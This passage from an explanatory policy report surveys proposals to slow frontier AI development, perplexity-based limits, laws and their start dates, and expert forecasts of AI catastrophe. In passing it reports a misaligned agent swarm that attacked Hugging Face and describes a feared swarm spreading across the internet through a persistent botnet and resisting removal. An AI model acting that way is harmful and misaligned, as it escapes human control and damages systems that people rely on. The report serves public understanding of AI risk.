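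In June, Amodei had wanted the government to have the power to block releases. Extending that power to training and internal use matters because OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Lifland estimates that the longer waiting period, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the automation of AI research by about two months.

The third principle has already been difficult to put into practice. Amodei writes that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has begun working with embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz thinks neither company has fully delivered the access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. The company being evaluated currently decides which secrets evaluators may see and how they must protect them, but a law could settle both questions.

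Mowshowitz supports the first two principles but doubts they would have much force. The largest companies already test their models and invite outside testers. A company could also write a risk report that met the rules without revealing much. A law would need to specify who judges the report and what happens if it is inadequate.

### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep expanding its models at full speed. He wrote this three days after OpenAI released Astra (The Next Web, *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposed a common measure companies could use to decide when to stop.

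A language model predicts text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time by giving every possible next token a probability. *Perplexity* is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, so a mean of one quarter gives a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and Pachocki argues that improvements in prediction are the main source of surprising new abilities.

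Pachocki wants companies to agree on a level they will not pass until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity, a measure of a model's prediction error, reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what those abilities will be. One milestone for going further could be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

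Companies may have little time to agree. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses measurements that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February. Models would take about 11 months to cross the window between log-perplexities of 0.70 and 0.68 at the old rate, and about seven weeks at the new one, though the new rate comes from less than a year of data.

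The measure is also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models each give the correct word a probability of one quarter. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity on that word is 4. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, so its perplexity is 2, although it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would appear closer to any limit. Companies could correct for this by measuring prediction per character, but they would have to agree on which text to use.

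Pachocki acknowledges this problem and several others, according to Mint's *Explained*. Perplexity does not measure the gains from reasoning before answering, which can be large. A limit on base models' perplexity also would not restrict what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. OpenAI traced the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack to that later training, so a perplexity limit alone would probably not have prevented it. Pachocki does propose combining perplexity with other measurements.

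The plan still lacks the details that would make it a commitment. Pachocki gave no first limit or starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He also did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters.

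Altman and Brockman took up the idea in a statement on 30 November, in which OpenAI proposes two principles. The first would limit how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, though the limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman want the test for the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the model.

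The first principle goes further than most safety proposals because it would apply even to a perfectly aligned AI. Its proponents argue that people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. But Altman himself called the principle "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

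OpenAI's position has changed considerably in a year. In late 2025, its *AI progress and recommendations* said that almost all uses of AI at the level of capability it had then should face minimal extra regulation. In June 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the company proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, should test the most capable models but have no power to approve or block them. By November it wanted developers to prove that their safeguards were sufficient before going further. These are changes in what OpenAI asks for, and no shared limit has yet stopped a training run.

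### Too weak, self-serving or a gift to China

Lifland welcomes much of Amodei's plan but thinks it falls short without an international agreement. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate.

Amodei's numbers partly support this criticism. He has suggested spending one or two extra years on alignment, but he puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. The United States would lose that lead if it took the extra time, unless China also slowed down or Chinese companies fell further behind. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz says he hopes to preserve the lead through three bills, including one on chip security.

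Some critics say that any American slowdown would help China. Freedom Bunker, for example, says sarcastically that it is sure China will adopt the same speed limit. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, argues that Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones and can steal American methods, so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. That would reduce China's gain from a slowdown but not remove it, since Chinese companies also do their own research.

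Others suspect that Amodei wants rules that favour his own company. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) makes this charge. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, as saying that companies with armies of lawyers would write the rules and shut others out. Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

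The concern about cost is plausible, because a new competitor would find compulsory tests and audits harder to afford than Anthropic would. But the rules would apply mainly to companies that train frontier models, which is already very expensive, and not to start-ups that build products on someone else's model. The choice of testers is a more serious worry, because examiners whom the industry selects or pays may be reluctant to fail a company. Government licensing could help, but only if the officials are independent too.

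Amodei also faces pressure from people who want much stricter limits. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that in November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

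An agreement between competing AI companies to slow development could break American antitrust law. OpenAI asked members of Congress in September whether it would be legal, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To 'Pace' AI Development*. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that nobody knows what pacing means or how anyone would enforce it. He expects governments to try it anyway once the speed of progress frightens people, and to choose a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

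### When the laws take effect

The European Union and several American states have passed laws on AI. The table orders them by when their duties or enforcement begin. The European dates include the changes described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and the New York dates come from WXXI News and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

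| Date | Place | What begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | California | SB 53: published safety frameworks, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
| 2 August 2026 | European Union | The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | European Union | Bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material |
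| 1 January 2027 | New York | The RAISE Act's safety duties for frontier developers, who must register from November 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | European Union | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit decisions |
| 2028 | Illinois | Audits |
| 2 August 2028 | European Union | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The European Union delayed its rules for high-risk AI by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by a year for regulated products. The delay doesn't affect the rules for general-purpose models, which are more relevant to the cyber incidents. But companies can now use AI in sensitive decisions for longer before the main European safeguards apply.

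American state laws could also lose force if Congress overrides them. In its June blueprint, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would replace state rules on the same frontier risks. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. The Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections may lead to new safety rules, but President Trump opposes broad restrictions, according to The Straits Times.

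Trump prefers a voluntary approach. On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

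International measures are at an earlier stage. In September the United States announced a channel through which it and China could report AI incidents to each other. It could stop one country from mistaking an AI accident for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't require either country to make its models safer. Britain also plans to pursue AI safety through the G20, a group of large economies.

### Which measures bind companies now

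The main advantage of OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's waiting period over most laws is that they took effect at the models' current level of capability. But the companies can end these measures themselves. Altman and Brockman say that the September pause put OpenAI at a real disadvantage against competitors and that they don't know whether other companies follow comparable standards. If rivals gain from OpenAI's caution, OpenAI will have less reason to pause next time.

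California's law, which is in force, requires reports that help outsiders notice a fault, but it gives no official the power to stop a training run. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company like Anthropic, which has just raised about $81 billion from investors.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, fine its developer and require the company to restrict or withdraw it. Of the laws in force, the Act comes closest to a binding rule that outsiders can check. It is weaker on models used only inside a company, because it applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market. A research model that attacked someone from inside an American company might never enter that market.

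None of these laws requires an independent team to show that safeguards work before a company trains a model like Astra or uses it internally. Amodei's second principle would come close, but it is only a proposal. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. If the damage AI could do doubled every 4 months, as in the earlier illustration, it would grow more than ninefold between early December 2026 and the start of 2028.

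## Expert judgement: surveys and dated forecasts

Illinois will not start its audits until 2028, and whether that is soon enough depends partly on when AI is likely to do serious harm. Experts can forecast when AI will have a particular ability, whether serious harm will follow, or whether safeguards will be ready first. These are separate questions, since a researcher can expect superhuman AI by 2030 and trust companies to control it, or expect slow progress and still fear attacks with today's models. Most surveys cover only abilities.

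### Forecasts of deaths and damage

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with *superforecasters*, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median answers of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

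The median expert and the median superforecaster on the panel both gave such an event, if it happens at all, a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these figures by the experts' median probability that it happens at all (62%) gives about a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035. These products are approximate because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

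The question's damage threshold is a hundred times higher than that of level three on the scale of harm, and the question leaves out serious injuries, so a level-three event should be more likely than these figures suggest. But some of the events that forecasters had in mind would not involve a failed safeguard. They most often expected cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by harm from military systems. An army that deliberately used an AI-guided weapon, for example, could kill 50 people while the weapon worked as intended.

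The panel thought a much larger catastrophe, in which AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, was far less likely. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the figures rise to 1% and 10%.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller incidents would lead to protective rules before a catastrophe on that scale, so the survey didn't settle the dispute about warning shots.

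It is also unclear how likely the panel considers rapid progress. In an earlier survey, the institute asked what percentage of panellists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match to reality. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* objected that the answers may not be probabilities. For example, someone certain that 30% of the panel would choose rapid progress would answer 30%, despite being certain that most panellists would not choose it.

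### Would safeguards be ready first?

The institute didn't ask experts whether safeguards will be ready before the harm. Its closest question was when the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The experts' figures for the major harm event reach 50% some time between 2035 and 2050, so they seem to expect governments to start restricting releases well before then.

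That is mildly encouraging for the correction forecast, but blocking one model doesn't show that safeguards work on the others. The two forecasts also don't show which event would come first, since a near miss or a smaller disaster might persuade a government to act. Some panellists expected a restriction to come late because voluntary restraint by companies would make it unnecessary. Two days after the survey closed, the United States suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

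*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Westerman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts see the group's answers between rounds and can revise their own. The experts estimated the probability that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, first if nobody added any AI-specific protections and then if companies and governments made practical, cost-effective safety efforts.

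In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without new protections. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities (Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026)). It stayed above 10% with practical protections, so the experts thought such measures would remove at most slightly more than half of that risk. For weapons and cyberattacks, the figure with protections was 12%, Rai reports in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*.

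Of the surveys here, this one most directly supports the forecast that serious harm will come before effective safeguards, because the experts doubted that affordable safeguards would be enough. The numbers are hard to believe, though. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks surely overlap, since a single cyberattack could count under several of them, but the study gives no combined figure.

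The definition of catastrophe was also broad. It included more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, as well as intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. And the study reports means, which a few very high answers can raise. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute also addressed safeguards in their November letter, but gave no probability.

### What AI researchers expect

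The best-known survey of AI researchers covers a worse outcome but sets no date. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. It published its latest results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, well before the Hugging Face attack. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid") reports that the project sent 19,874 invitations and had a response rate of about 10%.

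AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Just over half the researchers answered 10% or more.

People often change the meaning of this result when they shorten it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, told the broadcaster TVW that the median view is roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". But the question also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. It also sets no deadline, and a 10% risk spread over several centuries would call for a different response from a 10% risk before 2030. However, AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that researchers gave similar answers in 2023 to several versions of the question, including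 one limited to the next 100 years.

Survey results can depend as much on who answers as on how the questions are worded. The AI Impacts survey probably includes too few researchers from frontier companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on, and those researchers may expect faster change. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier laboratories. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median answer of between 40% and 60% to a similar extinction question. People who attend a talk on extinction are presumably more worried about it than most.

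In a smaller poll in October, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether AI could become a major threat to humanity within five years, and nearly two thirds found this plausible (Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, "Does AI threaten humanity?"). This result is harder to interpret than a probability estimate because a person could call an event plausible at 2% or at 60%.

Forecasts of when AI will have particular abilities vary even more. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave the same chance of every occupation being automated only by 2098. These answers are hard to reconcile, because few occupations would need people if machines were better and cheaper at every task. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was less certain that artificial general intelligence (AGI)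 would arrive at all. If it arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The best-known AI questions on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts and build a track record, are also about when general AI will arrive.

### Warnings with dates

Individual experts have made more specific predictions than those in the surveys. In his September essay, Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a more capable swarm, as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the entire internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

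Amodei's warning is about what a swarm could do, so a year without such a swarm would not refute it, but a controlled test could. In September 2027, researchers could give the most capable agents an isolated copy of many ordinary networks and see whether the agents spread, survived attempts to remove them and kept control. If the agents failed even with their safeguards off, Amodei would have been wrong about the timing. If they succeeded, he would have been right about the capability, but the test would not show whether a real swarm would try to do this.

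Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has said the country should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical national infrastructure in the next two years, as The Straits Times reported on 30 November. This advice doesn't include a probability. People could also argue about whether such an attack has already happened, because Britain counts government among its critical infrastructure sectors and Burnham thinks AI helped the people who attacked the benefits system in November. A useful test of whether such an attack has occurred would need to define how much of the work AI must do and how much disruption counts.

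At a summit in Dublin in October, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called recent incidents involving AI agents early "warning shots". According to Rai, he said today's systems can't yet do the damage that may become possible in the coming years, but that major incidents could come as early as 2027 if companies and governments don't strengthen their security. Hassabis connects the harm to missing safeguards, as the harm-first forecast does. But if 2027 passes without a major incident, he could say that security had improved, so testing his prediction also requires a measure of security.

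In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next ten years above 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly, but its summary shortens the period to "this decade", which leaves about four years instead of ten.

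Other estimates are higher. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50% but gives no date. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Both phrases are too vague to check.

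The table sets out what could count against each of the dated claims.

| Who | Claim | Period | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A misaligned swarm could take over the internet | March to September 2027 | The best agents fail in a realistic simulation |
| National Cyber Security Centre | Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on infrastructure | About two years | No such attack, though preparing could still have been sensible |
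| Hassabis | Major incidents could begin if security doesn't improve | From 2027 | Several years of weak security without a major incident |
| Hubinger | Extinction is more than 10% likely | To September 2036 | Survival, but only slightly |
| Williams | Extinction is 70% likely without regulation or a slowdown | To September 2029 | Survival without regulation or a slowdown |

Survival would count only slightly against Hubinger's estimate, because survival is likely even if the risk is 10%. Suppose someone in 2026 thought it equally likely that the true risk was 10% or almost zero. If humanity were still here in 2036, their confidence in the lower figure should rise only from 50% to about 53%. If the higher figure were 70% instead of 10%, their confidence in the lower one should rise to about 77%.

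### Reasons for doubt

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks people exaggerate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover. He considers centralised control of AI the greater danger, because he expects AI to determine what information people see. If he is right, a safety rule that only the largest companies could afford to follow might increase that danger by centralising control further.

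Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that language models are unreliable in unfamiliar situations and that making them larger won't fix this. That is a reason to expect general AI later, but an unreliable agent could still do a lot of damage in a power grid. Marcus also supports regulation. Zuckerberg is optimistic about safeguards, which he expects customers and liability to bring about.

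Others doubt that AI could carry out the physical steps needed to cause mass death. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that making a virus depends on the right sequence, temperature and order of assembly, and that one misplaced piece can ruin the virus. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much smarter AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. The trial with novices partly supports Xing, but it used 2025 models, and Larsen is talking about superintelligence.

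Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, says "we are very far away" from an AI that escapes and kills millions, and he worries far more about an escaped virus (Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*). His view is more reassuring about an AI takeover than about lesser harms. The forecasting panel worried mainly about infrastructure failures and cyberattacks, which can happen without an AI escaping.

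Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that predictions of extinction can't be falsified. That is a fair criticism of estimates without a date or mechanism. It applies much less to a forecast of 50 deaths by 2031, which anyone will be able to check if they can agree on whether AI was the cause.

### Who gains from alarm or calm

Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that sell them. Their warnings may exaggerate how powerful a product is and encourage rules that smaller competitors can't afford to comply with. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* ("The chance of human extinction exists, says a former researcher at big AI laboratories"), Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites suspicion because a laboratory pays her. Safety organisations also depend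 on donors who take the danger seriously.

Playing down the risk can also be profitable. Meta wants to release agents without waiting for its competitors, and Nvidia sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. Coxon said that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that senior people often sound more moderate in the press than in private (Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026)). He gave up his job, which makes a marketing motive less likely but doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

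Selection bias may distort the public debate more than dishonesty does. Employees who think the risk is tiny have little reason to resign in public or record an interview about extinction. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed Irving and Phuong for a series whose sample it admits isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, and safety staff are over-represented.

### How accurate earlier forecasts were

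Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes, because none has happened. Forecasters have a record on AI capabilities, and academic experts have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In 2016, the researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. By the end of 2024, the estimate had fallen to 18 years. If the first forecast had been about right, the estimate would have fallen by about eight years, but it fell by 27. The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded from recent test results that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Britain's AI Security Institute also underestimated how fast models would improve at cyber tasks.

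Insiders have tended to expect AI to progress faster than it has. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. At the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete only about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person five hours. Amodei predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, a deadline that is still a year away. Progress has also been slower than in *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent.

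AI capabilities have tended to advance faster than surveys predicted but slower than the boldest insiders did. This gives some reason to expect dangerous abilities earlier than the median expert does. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But people who predict test scores well may still predict harm poorly, because harm also depends on what attackers, defenders and regulators do.

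One of the panel's forecasts will provide an early check on harm. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. By 2031, those figures rise to $46 billion and $70 billion. These losses come from many separate crimes, so they could pass $70 billion a year without a single level-three event. Changes in how many victims report a crime would also affect the total.

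### Acting on incomplete evidence

Governments have to decide what to do before anyone knows which forecasters are right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may get hurt in the meantime.

People who disagree about the forecasts can still agree on some decisions. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 2031. Someone who puts that chance at 10% would expect the safeguard to prevent $5 billion of damage on average, and a sceptic who puts it at 2% would expect $1 billion. Both should support the safeguard if it costs $500 million, but only the person with the higher estimate should if it costs $3 billion.

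Slowing development has a larger downside than some other safeguards, because it also delays whatever good AI would do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the same panel thinks rapid progress could mean over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers preferred faster global progress over the next five years, 34% preferred slower progress and 29% preferred the current pace. Far more of them, 72%, favoured more research on AI safety, which has a smaller downside.
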